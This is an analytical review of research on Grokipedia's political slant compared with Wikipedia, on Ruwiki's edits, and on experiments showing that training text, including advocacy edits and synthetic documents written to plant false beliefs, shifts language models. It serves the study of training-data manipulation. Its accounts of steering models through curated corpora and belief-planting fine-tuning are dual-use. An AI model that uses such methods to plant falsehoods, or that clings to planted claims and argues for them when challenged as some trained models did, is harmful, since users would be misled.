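The *lean shift* is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's for the same person, so a positive number means that Grokipedia's version reads as if a more conservative author had written it.

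Both encyclopedias report, for example, that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law in 2019 that banned most abortions after about six weeks. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him a "longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives goes from almost 0 to almost 1. Over the whole biography, DeWine's lean rises from 0.056 to 0.182, which is typical for a Republican.

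| Biographies in February 2026 | Change in "supports conservatives" | Change in "supports liberals" | Average lean shift | Share that moved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 572 Republicans | +0.129 | +0.002 | +0.126 | 89% |
| 590 Democrats | +0.044 | +0.043 | +0.001 | 53% |

For comparison, the average shift across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of them not of politicians, was 0.002. The pattern also persisted through the site's apparent rewrite in March. In November, the same Republicans had an average shift of 0.125 and the same Democrats 0.000.

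These averages look like favouritism towards Republicans. Koch and Posztos then brought in DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress and that runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative. For the 1,022 politicians who have a score, lean rises with conservatism in both encyclopedias, but the slope is 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia. The shift between them is approximately

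$$\text{lean shift} \approx 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{score}$$

The biography of a conservative with a score of 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and that of a liberal at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift is zero near a score of −0.3. Democrats fall on both sides of that score, so about half of their biographies move left and half move right, and their average barely changes.

On Grokipedia, the push to the right grows with a politician's conservatism, and the slope is roughly double Wikipedia's, both within each party and across the two. If the encyclopedia simply favoured Republicans, it would push all of them to the right by a similar amount, whatever their voting records, and would not move the most liberal Democrats to the left. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may be writing about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which it could do without any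 instruction to help one side.

The stretching isn't quite even, however. The constant of 0.067 means that a politician with a score of zero still moves right, although zero on this scale is not a natural political centre. The table also shows that Republican biographies gained only conservative-sounding sentences, while Democratic ones gained conservative- and liberal-sounding sentences in equal measure. Grokipedia may be adding praise to Republicans' biographies and a mixture of praise and criticism to Democrats'. This would fit Triedman and Mantzarlis's impression from a few articles, including those on Keir Starmer and the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, that Grokipedia emphasised alleged controversies more. If so, the Democrats' average of zero conceals a difference in treatment.

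The main weakness of the measure is that the classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views. Many of DeWine's opponents, for example, would also call him a longstanding pro-life advocate. An encyclopedia that wrote more about politicians' positions, but neutrally, might therefore produce a steeper slope. Two checks partly address this problem. The slopes differ by about the same ratio in the third of pairs where the articles are closest in length, so extra length is not the cause. Phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress also became more common in Grokipedia's Republican biographies, which suggests a change in vocabulary, and this evidence doesn't depend on the classifier.

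Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grokipedia helped candidates whom Musk supported. His political action committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample in 2024 or 2026. Their average shift was 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without that spending. The difference of 0.016 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.072, so Grokipedia may have given the supported candidates no extra help or a modest amount. The test could rule out only an extra shift of more than half what the other Republicans received. Grokipedia also didn't edit the supported candidates' articles more often during the campaign. The result doesn't cover people Musk cares about for other reasons, such as his critics.

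### Ruwiki's changes to Russian Wikipedia

Ruwiki is a copy of Russian Wikipedia that its operator changed to fit Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.9 million articles between May and September 2023. Ruwiki runs on the same software as Wikipedia and had kept Wikipedia's revision numbers, so the researchers could find the exact version of each article that Ruwiki had copied and extract every sentence its editors had added, deleted or altered.

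Ruwiki left 97.3% of the articles unchanged, and another 0.9% were missing or inaccessible. Its editors changed only 1.75%, and nearly half of those changes affected only formatting, references, images or categories. But the changed articles accounted for 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and Wikipedia's editors had undone each other's work on them almost twice as often as on the rest. Around 44% of the content changes reassigned territory, altered passages on international sanctions, or replaced terms for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's editors often added links to Russian government sites and removed links to Ukrainian and EU ones. They worked mainly in office hours and did little at weekends, which suggests they were paid staff.

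Ruwiki's editors altered a few disputed facts and terms, so an average similarity score for the whole encyclopedia would be close to 1 and would not reveal that anything important had changed. Averages for Grokipedia have the same problem, and Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their method can miss a single changed word. Grok rewrote long passages, mostly changing their tone, selection of material and sources. Finding small changes like Ruwiki's requires comparing the texts sentence by sentence, which is harder for Grokipedia because it doesn't publish Wikipedia-style revision histories.

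According to Trokhymovych and colleagues, Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on the encyclopedia, so how such edits affect a model is a practical question in Russia too.

### Whether Wikipedia is a fair yardstick

These studies all measure how much the texts differ from Wikipedia. Musk complains that Wikipedia leans left. If so, a move to the right could bring an article closer to neutral.

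There is evidence for his premise. According to Mohammadi and Yasseri's summary, the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found in 2012 that Wikipedia's articles on American politics had a modest left-leaning slant, which faded over time. In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado found a mild or moderate tendency for Wikipedia's articles to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. The ratings that Vlahos and colleagues collected also point to a small tilt towards socially liberal politicians.

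In a later study, from 2018, Greenstein and Zhu found less bias in articles with more revisions. Two studies, one by Mohammadi and Yasseri and the other by Mehdizadeh and colleagues, sampled Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages, which should therefore be among its best. Wikipedia may be a poorer standard of comparison for an obscure politician whose article only two or three people have edited.

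The objection is most serious for the counts of bad sources. Wikipedia's editors avoid the sources on their own blacklist, so Wikipedia is bound to score well against it. The list is also politically disputed. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who became one of its leading critics, has argued that editors should accept The Epoch Times as a reliable source, according to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. The dispute extends to the meaning of neutrality, which Wikipedia's policy defines as a faithful and proportional summary of the best available sources, according to Tech Policy Press. Whoever decides which sources are best therefore largely decides what counts as neutral.

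Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated their count with ratings that Hause Lin and colleagues had compiled, independently of Wikipedia, from several expert assessments of news sites. The gap narrowed, with sites scoring 0.6 or more out of 1 receiving 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites in the lowest fifth of the scale received 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, three times their share on Wikipedia. Expert raters might share some of the outlook of Wikipedia's editors, and neither set of ratings covers most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite. Triedman disclosed that he works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia. The pair published their data, so others can repeat the count with different ratings.

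Vlahos and colleagues faced a similar problem, because they had given their judges a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's. When they removed it and reran 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The wording of the prompt therefore mattered little, but the judges may still not be independent of Wikipedia, since they probably learned much of what an encyclopedia should sound like from reading it.

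The slopes that Koch and Posztos measured are better evidence against the idea that Grokipedia is correcting a left-wing bias. A correction should move most political biographies to the right by a similar amount, without moving those of the most liberal politicians further left. Wikipedia may well treat some conservatives unfairly, and some of Grokipedia's changes may fix that, but doubling the distance between the parties' biographies is a different kind of change from correcting a bias.

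### The case for Grokipedia

Some critics of Wikipedia see improvements in Grokipedia. An UnHerd article cites the entry on the theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, where Grokipedia left out Wikipedia's warning that this is a conspiracy theory. Dropping the label is defensible because scientists dispute the origin of the virus. The article also says that early reports on Grokipedia's accuracy were mixed, and that the climate writer Roger Pielke was among those who had found falsehoods.

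Sanger (2025), in *Grokipedia*, complained of repetition and "vague word salads" but was impressed that a new encyclopedia had opened with almost 900,000 articles, most of them substantial and full of reasonably well-assembled facts. He judged it "somewhat passable" overall and warned that readers would also learn falsehoods, including an invented reason for his conversion to Christianity.

Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, gave a harsher and more detailed verdict a year later. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry about him, which also explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Grok had apparently invented only seven of the errors outright. A separate entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's 700-word article on him had no errors, but it dwelt on trivial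 events and contained no criticism of his work. Adair concluded that AI is good at finding obscure details and context and can add balance where an article needs it. He thinks Wikipedia's overworked editors should learn from this.

Wikipedia's editors may already be responding to Grokipedia. Bayer and Mitchsavl describe a study in which two economists, Tin Cheuk Leung and Koleman Strumpf, compared Wikipedia biographies that had a Grokipedia counterpart with similar ones that did not. In the three weeks after Grokipedia's launch, the biographies with a counterpart were edited more than the others, especially where the two texts differed most. Some editors may have been borrowing good material from Grokipedia, and others may just have been reacting to the publicity. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the effect lasted.

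Yasseri accepts that Wikipedia is biased but expects an AI alternative to be "the same at best", in the words of his essay's title. In *Grokipedia*, published by Trinity College Dublin, he argues that polished prose can hide bias so well that readers no longer realise other perspectives exist. Readers who distrust Wikipedia can at least look up its editors' arguments with each other.

### From the text to a model

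None of these researchers trained a model on either text, and the size of a difference between two encyclopedias is a poor guide to its effect on a model trained on them. The clearest differences are in the citations, which may be missing from the training data if a developer removes reference lists, as NVIDIA did. Where Grok copied Wikipedia, adding Grokipedia to the training data mainly repeats the same account.

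The rewritten biographies could matter more, especially those of obscure politicians about whom the training data contains little else. But a model might learn the facts of DeWine's career from Grokipedia without picking up its tone, or it might pick up the tone and apply it to politicians who don't appear in Grokipedia. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes only by training models on the texts and then questioning the models.

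## Experiments that train models on one encyclopedia or another

Researchers have trained matching pairs of models on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, and more recently on Grokipedia and English Wikipedia. In both cases the choice of encyclopedia changed the results, mostly in the direction expected from the texts. But the experiments were small compared with the training of a commercial model, and neither tested whether a model came to believe different facts.

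### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, used an older technology called word embeddings. Each word in their study was represented by a list of 300 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. A program adjusts the arrows until words used in similar contexts point in similar directions. Developers often built software on ready-made embeddings, many of them trained on Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts used two sets that another team had made with the same algorithm, one from each encyclopedia, plus a third from the *People's Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper.

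They wanted to know whether a word like "democracy" sits closer to "stability" or to "chaos" in each set. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a target word $t$, a set of positive words $A$ and a set of negative words $B$, the association is

$$s(t) = \operatorname{mean}_{p \in A}\cos(t, p) - \operatorname{mean}_{q \in B}\cos(t, q)$$

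Suppose, with invented numbers, that "democracy" has a cosine of 0.40 with "stability" and 0.25 with "chaos" in the Wikipedia set. Its association is the difference, 0.15. If the Baidu figures are 0.30 and 0.35, the association is −0.05, which is 0.20 lower. Yang and Roberts averaged such differences over many words and divided by the standard deviation to get an effect size. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the effect size here would be −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

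A result from a single word could be a fluke, so for most categories the researchers started with one representative word, took the 50 nearest words from each encyclopedia's embedding, and had three native speakers remove the ones that did not belong. They also used two sets of positive and negative words. One followed the themes of Communist Party propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The other came from a general dictionary of Chinese evaluative words.

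| Category | Stability and prosperity vs chaos and decline | General positive vs negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| The Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* |
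| People the party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |

A negative number means that the Baidu embedding is less favourable than Wikipedia's, and an asterisk marks results with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Of the 20 results, 18 have the sign that Yang and Roberts predicted. With both word sets, the largest effects concern the party rather than democracy, and Baidu's text associates the party with much more positive words than Wikipedia's does. The embedding from the *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia's in broadly the same way.

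The clearest exception is people the party denounces, such as dissidents. With the general word list, Baidu's embedding was more favourable to them than Wikipedia's. Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike hardly mentions them. It had no page for the activist Wu'erkaixi, for instance, and returned an error when Yang and Roberts tried to create one. If a name rarely appears in the training text, the program has little data for positioning it. Censorship by omission may therefore leave a model with little information about people rather than negative associations with them, and a test that measures only negative associations would miss this.

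They then tested whether these differences affected a working product. They labelled about 5,000 Chinese news headlines as positive, negative or neutral, and trained three kinds of classifier to tell the positive ones from the negative ones. They trained each kind once with each embedding, using the same labels, and tested them on Google News headlines that contained the political words.

Classifiers using the Baidu embedding rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively than classifiers using the Wikipedia embedding, and rated headlines about people the party praises more positively. One headline quoted Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The human label was positive, but the simplest classifier labeled it negative with Baidu's embedding and positive with Wikipedia's. For headlines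 about social control, surveillance and the party, the classifiers showed little or no reliable difference, even though the embeddings themselves differed on these topics.

The effect was smaller with more accurate classifiers. The average shift on headlines about freedom was −0.13 with the simplest classifier and −0.04 with the most accurate one, a small neural network. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either encyclopedia (for the neural network, 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia). A developer who compared only accuracy would have picked Baidu Baike and not noticed the political difference.

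Yang and Roberts could not isolate the effect of censorship, because Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia and was written by different people. Censorship also affects who volunteers and what they know, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would have looked like. The experiment does show that replacing one encyclopedia with the other produces a political difference in software built on it. But embeddings are much simpler than chatbots. They give each word one fixed meaning, cannot answer questions, and have no later training stage to shape their behavior.

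### Partisan news and forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) describe a related experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-wing, centrist and right-wing material from news sites and from the forum Reddit. They scored each model with the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on economic and social scales from −10 to 10.

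Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right, but most of the shifts were small. The big exception was RoBERTa, which became much more liberal after training on left-wing Reddit posts, going from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. On average, RoBERTa's social score changed by 1.60 points after training on Reddit and 0.64 after training on news. An encyclopedia reads more like news than like Reddit, so these results alone would suggest that training on one has a modest effect. Feng and colleagues also trained the model for longer on more partisan text, and this did not drive it to either extreme.

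The quiz is crude, as they acknowledge, with vague statements and an unclear scoring system. Their second test is more informative because it measured the models' behavior. They trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, and the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with left-wing ones such as CNN. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. A slant in the training text had affected a task that didn't involve giving political opinions.

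In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues adapted models to particular news, television and radio sources. They found that the models' outputs helped predict how those sources' audiences answered surveys, which suggests that a model can learn the outlook of a text as well as its vocabulary.

### Wikipedia and Grokipedia

The only published experiment that trains a model on Grokipedia seems to be in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). Most of the paper is about whether chatbots treat left-wing and right-wing users differently. The training experiment, at the end, tests whether this treatment depends on the training text.

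The researchers identified Wikipedia articles about politics and politicians and kept the 52,304 that had a counterpart in Grokipedia. They then fine-tuned two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 8 billion and 32 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on the Wikipedia articles and another on the Grokipedia articles, in a single pass over about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger. They used QLoRA, a memory-saving method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

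Elbouanani and colleagues tested models in debates. A model first gave its view on a Political Compass statement, then a second model, playing a user, spent five turns trying to persuade it. The researchers assigned each user a political outlook, from radical left to radical right, and separately told it which side of the statement to defend. A left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because the state has no right to take the money. This design separates the model's reaction to a conclusion from its reaction to the politics of the user arguing for it.

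Other language models then labelled each reply as challenging, qualifying, accepting or amplifying the user's argument. The last two count as *adoption*. The labels agreed well with human ones in a check of 100 replies. The main result is the *left-minus-right gap*, which is the probability that the tested model adopts a left-wing user's argument minus the probability that it adopts a right-wing user's. It adjusts for the side the user defends, the model's starting position, and the user's apparent expertise and style. A gap of 10 points would mean, for example, that the model adopts 50% of left-wing users' arguments and 40% of right-wing users'.

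| Left-minus-right gap, in percentage points | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| After training on Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| After training on Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

It would be a mistake to credit Grokipedia with the whole distance from the first row to the last. Training on Wikipedia narrowed the gap too, so some of the change comes from training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. The total change splits into two parts:

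$$\underbrace{G_{\text{Grok}} - G_{\text{base}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{Wiki}} - G_{\text{base}})}_{\text{any encyclopedia}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{Grok}} - G_{\text{Wiki}})}_{\text{choice of source}}$$

Using the paper's unrounded contrasts, the choice of source accounts for −14.4 of the smaller model's −17.5 change (about 82%) and −8.5 of the larger model's −14.2 change (about 60%). The remainders are −3.1 and −5.7. The 95% confidence intervals for the source effect run from −16.9 to −11.9 for the smaller model and from −10.8 to −6.2 for the larger one, so chance variation between debate questions can't explain the effect.

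These intervals do not cover variation between training runs. All runs used the same random seed, and training on the same articles with a different seed might have given a somewhat different gap. The effect has the same direction in both sizes of model, which is reassuring, but two models are too few to tell whether larger models' beliefs are generally harder to change.

The experiment also can't show which of Grokipedia's differences from Wikipedia affected the models. One candidate is the pattern Koch and Posztos measured, in which Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans are further to the right than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of Democrats show no shift on average. Whatever the cause, the models evidently learned more than facts about particular politicians, because the effect appeared in debates about general propositions, such as whether a company's only duty is to its shareholders.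 Neither encyclopedia contains text in that debate format.

### Whether Grokipedia corrected the models

Training on Grokipedia brought both gaps close to zero. Some readers will see this as a correction, and they have a point. Before the training, the models were more likely to accept an argument for the same conclusion when it came from the left, which is hard to defend as neutral. Across all four base models that Elbouanani and colleagues tested, the models adopted a user's conservative position 37.0% of the time when the user argued for it from the left and 10.8% of the time when the user argued from the radical right.

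But a gap of zero is fair only if the arguments on each side are equally good. Human annotators checked that a sample of the arguments was comparable in quality, which offers some reassurance but doesn't prove that the whole set was balanced. The left-right comparison also leaves out the extremes. In the smaller model, Grokipedia training reversed the order of the raw adoption rates, and the shift was strongest towards radical-right users, whose assigned reasoning included ethnonationalist and authoritarian ideas. Becoming even-handed would not by itself produce that pattern. However, the paper presents the reversal as descriptive, and the adjusted gap of −1.2 is too small to distinguish from zero.

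The larger model's result also calls for caution because a gap in percentage points has to shrink if a model comes to accept or reject nearly every argument. After Grokipedia training, the larger model's confidence interval was only about half as wide as after Wikipedia training, as might happen in that case. The smaller model's interval did not narrow like this. Elbouanani and colleagues plot rates relative to each model's average, so their plots don't show how often the models adopted arguments overall.

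This amount of Grokipedia text happened to bring the models' gap to zero, although the training did not aim for that. A larger amount might have pushed the gap past zero. An owner who wanted a particular result could presumably adjust the amount until the models produced it on the test.

The gap also measures only one kind of bias. All four base models strongly preferred progressive conclusions. By the last turn, they had adopted 68.4% of arguments for progressive conclusions and 26.7% of arguments for conservative ones. That difference is much larger than the gap in the table, but the source comparison does not show whether Grokipedia training changed it.

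The experiment also did not test any factual claim on which the two encyclopedias disagree. A model could become more receptive to right-wing arguments about tax while giving the same answers about vaccines or the 2020 election. Receptiveness is closer to framing than to belief, and finding out whether the model's factual answers changed would need different questions.

### How a slant spreads, and why the comparison needs a second corpus

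Other fine-tuning experiments make it more plausible that a slant in a set of articles would affect a model's answers on unrelated topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned one version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions that favoured free markets, and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. All the answers were defensible and written in dry academic prose. The two models then moved in opposite directions on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday preferences such as food and holidays, while their answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

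Graham and colleagues explain the effect by saying that a set of answers implies a certain kind of author, and that training on the answers makes the model write as that author on other subjects too. The effect was weaker when they rewrote the same answers in a typical chatbot style. This is a reason to think encyclopedias could have a similar effect, since their prose is closer to the academic version, although articles are a different kind of training text from questions and answers.

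The researchers also put five of the training examples in the system prompt of an unmodified GPT-4.1. This moved its answers in the same direction, but by less. Slanted text may therefore somewhat affect a model's answers on other subjects even when the model only reads it while answering, as with a page it has looked up.

Two of their results show how easily an experimenter could misread such a shift. Training on their "balanced" economics answers moved the model to the right of where it began. Training on right-leaning economics made the model's answers more extreme on prompts designed to draw out both hard-left and hard-right views, so part of the effect was to loosen the model's restraint in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, its extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones.

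In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead, both copies' political answers changed in much the same way, with no consistent partisan direction. For example, both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0 out of 9, while the original model had answered 5. Some of their explanations were incoherent.

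If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, he might well have concluded that Southern teams had changed its politics. The coastal copy showed that the training itself was responsible. The Wikipedia copy serves as the same kind of control in the Grokipedia experiment, so the difference between the two copies is better evidence of Grokipedia's effect than the change from the base model.

Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, so it is not a perfectly neutral control. Training on it didn't make the models more receptive to the left, which a strong leftward slant in its articles might have done. But the base models had almost certainly learned from Wikipedia already, so training them on part of it again doesn't show much about its original effect. Training a third copy on the same amount of non-political text would have shown how much of the smaller change came from political articles and how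 much from fine-tuning of any kind.

### Advocacy edits to Wikipedia

People other than its owner can also steer a reference corpus. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to articles about restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. The group had made 125 tracked edits to 115 pages. The researchers used three methods to test whether text like this influences a language model.

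The first compares gradients, which describe how training on a piece of text would nudge each of a model's weights. If an edit and a question would nudge the weights in similar directions, the edit is probably relevant to how the model handles the question. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to compare 36 of the group's sections with 36 others from the same articles. It included 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 ordinary questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. The group's sections made up 68% of the five highest-scoring texts for the animal welfare questions. For the ordinary questions, they made up 52%, about what chance would produce.

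Their second method estimates what would have happened if one document had been left out of training. They fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 118 of the group's sections and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then worked backwards through every step of training to calculate how much each document had improved the model's predictions. They repeated this with five random orderings of the documents. In all five, the ten most influential documents for animal welfare questions came from the group. For ordinary questions, four to six of the top ten did.

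The most influential edits gave concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Short statements of a politician's position had much less influence.

Finally, they fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on the group's sections and another on the unrelated passages, then measured each copy's perplexity on both sets of text (lower perplexity means better prediction).

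| Perplexity | On the group's sections | On the unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the group's sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on the unrelated passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Brazilek and colleagues report that training on the advocacy text cut perplexity by 32% compared with the other trained copy. The reduction is 29% compared with the base model. In the abstract, they call the test text "held-out", meaning that the model had not seen it in training, but in the methods section they describe testing each copy on the same two sets used for training. If so, much of the improvement could come from memorizing those passages.

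Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods measure prediction rather than what a chatbot would tell a user. A model can get better at predicting a paragraph about caged hens without becoming more critical of a restaurant when someone asks where to eat. In addition, the controls are about subjects other than animal welfare, so the results mostly show that text about animal welfare helps a model with questions about that subject. To show that the edits changed the model's account, the researchers would need to compare the model with a copy trained on the same articles without the edits.

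They also claim that the edits have already shaped how the leading commercial models discuss animal welfare, because those models train on Wikipedia. They estimate that the effect on those models is only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. This estimate looks much too optimistic. They assume that every known training mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight, which some recent ones do not, and they multiply that weight by the number of passes over the text, even though developers often apply the weight by making extra passes.

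The fine-tuning experiments are also the wrong comparison for a full training run, because half of their documents came from the group. If the group's 118 sections averaged 500 tokens, nine passes over them would total about 530,000 tokens, or one in every 28 million in a training run of 15 trillion. Brazilek and colleagues reply that news reports and campaign websites repeat the same facts, so the edits aren't the only source for them. But if a model can learn the facts from those pages, the edits add less to what it learns.

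Gnauck belongs to the group whose edits the paper examines, and all three authors disclose ties to animal welfare research organisations. The evidence that the group changed Wikipedia is solid, even if the effect on models is debatable. The group's additions are factual and passed Wikipedia's normal review, but a few volunteers chose which facts to add. Their choices framed the subject in a community-edited corpus, and companies and governments could use the same method.

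Commenters on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the research on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether this breaks Wikipedia's rules. Some pointed to the ban on recruiting people to sway the site's decisions. Others answered that the ban concerns disputes between editors and does not stop anyone from inviting newcomers to improve articles. Either way, Wikipedia's editors can see all 125 edits and reverse any they consider unbalanced.

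### From fine-tuning to a full training run

The Grokipedia experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining. The fine-tuning text consisted entirely of political articles. Four passes over the same 165 million tokens would make up about 0.004% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run, alongside news, books and forums that describe the same politicians differently. The models were also trained on the articles last, with no post-training afterwards to restore their usual behaviour. The experiment is a better guide to what could happen if a company added such text late in training or built it into post-training examples.

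In other respects, the experiment may understate the effect. Grokipedia has millions of articles, but the models were trained on only about 52,000 of them, once each. QLoRA easily changes a model's manner but is probably a poor way to teach it thousands of new facts. The Qwen models also started with whatever they had already learned about the same subjects from the rest of the web.

Some evidence exists at the scale of pretraining, but it is only correlational. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorts documents from openly published training sets into left, neutral and right, and reports that the political stances in the data correlate strongly with those of the models. In most cases the models' stances were already present before post-training. This fits the idea that pretraining text shapes a model's politics, but models trained on different data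 usually differ in many other ways.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that would come closer to really swapping one encyclopedia for another. It requires a model whose developer has published the training data and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers return to one of those copies, alter selected documents in the data that came next, and rerun that part of the training, so the rerun differs from the original only in the altered documents. An experimenter could use this method to replace Wikipedia's articles with Grokipedia's at their natural share of the training text.

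In one experiment, researchers selected documents that mention both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital. Adding these documents to the training data did not guarantee that the model learned the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. Current methods of identifying relevant documents evidently miss some of what a model learns from. Replacing an encyclopedia's page on a subject could therefore change less than its owner hopes, because the model may still learn the old account from other pages.

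Researchers can also train a model from scratch on a chosen corpus. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of about 7 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of text, all from before 1913, and it performed reasonably well at understanding language. That is several times as much text as English Wikipedia contains, so an encyclopedia could supply only part of such a model's training text. But a university group could train two models of this size that differ only in which encyclopedia they were trained on.

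Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models of any size trained on different encyclopedias. SpaceXAI could run this experiment more easily than anyone, but it has not said whether it has tried.

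## Experiments with documents written to change a model's beliefs

The best evidence on how training text changes a model's factual answers comes from experiments that test one claim at a time. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, train a second model on them, and test whether the second model now believes the claim. They usually choose a false claim, because the model is unlikely to have learned it already. The documents imitate news reports, textbook passages and other ordinary pretraining text, so the method resembles what an encyclopedia curated by a model's owner might do, but with far more text per claim.

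### Which false claims take hold

In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and generally used 40,000 documents. The false claims in the documents ranged from slightly altered news to nonsense. One was that twelve countries had bid to host the 2034 football World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. Another was that the answer to a sum depends on where in the world you work it out.

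The trained models' answers agreed with most of the false claims, on both multiple-choice and open questions. In the hardest test, the model read a true account and a false one and had to reason about which was more likely. Scores on this test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible.

Different tests sometimes gave conflicting results for the same model. Haiku was trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. It then used the false law to solve a physics problem, but picked the true law when shown both. If a belief has to be consistent across tasks, the model had only partly acquired this one. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a forum post that replicates some of this work, argues that measurement is the core difficulty, because a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies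 rather than a single belief that can be looked up.

Some of the scores for recent events also overstate the effect of training. Wang and colleagues picked surprising true events, such as an air crash in South Korea that killed 179 people, and trained the model on documents in which the plane landed safely. Models that hadn't been trained on these documents often preferred the less dramatic version anyway.

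### How deep the change goes

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built a tougher set of tests and applied it to 24 false claims, mostly using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They compared document training with two methods that need less computation. One was a system prompt containing arguments for the claim, the most effective of 20 they tried. The other was mechanistic editing, which alters the weights that link a subject to one of its attributes.

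Their first group of tests measured generality, meaning whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the models for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on documents mostly carried the false temperature into these tasks, as did models that had only read it in a system prompt, but models changed by mechanistic editing mostly did not.

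Trained and prompted models responded differently when the researchers challenged them. The researchers told each model that somebody had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim was true, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained models mostly kept it, except for the least plausible claims. Some trained models tried to persuade the second model with details from their training documents.

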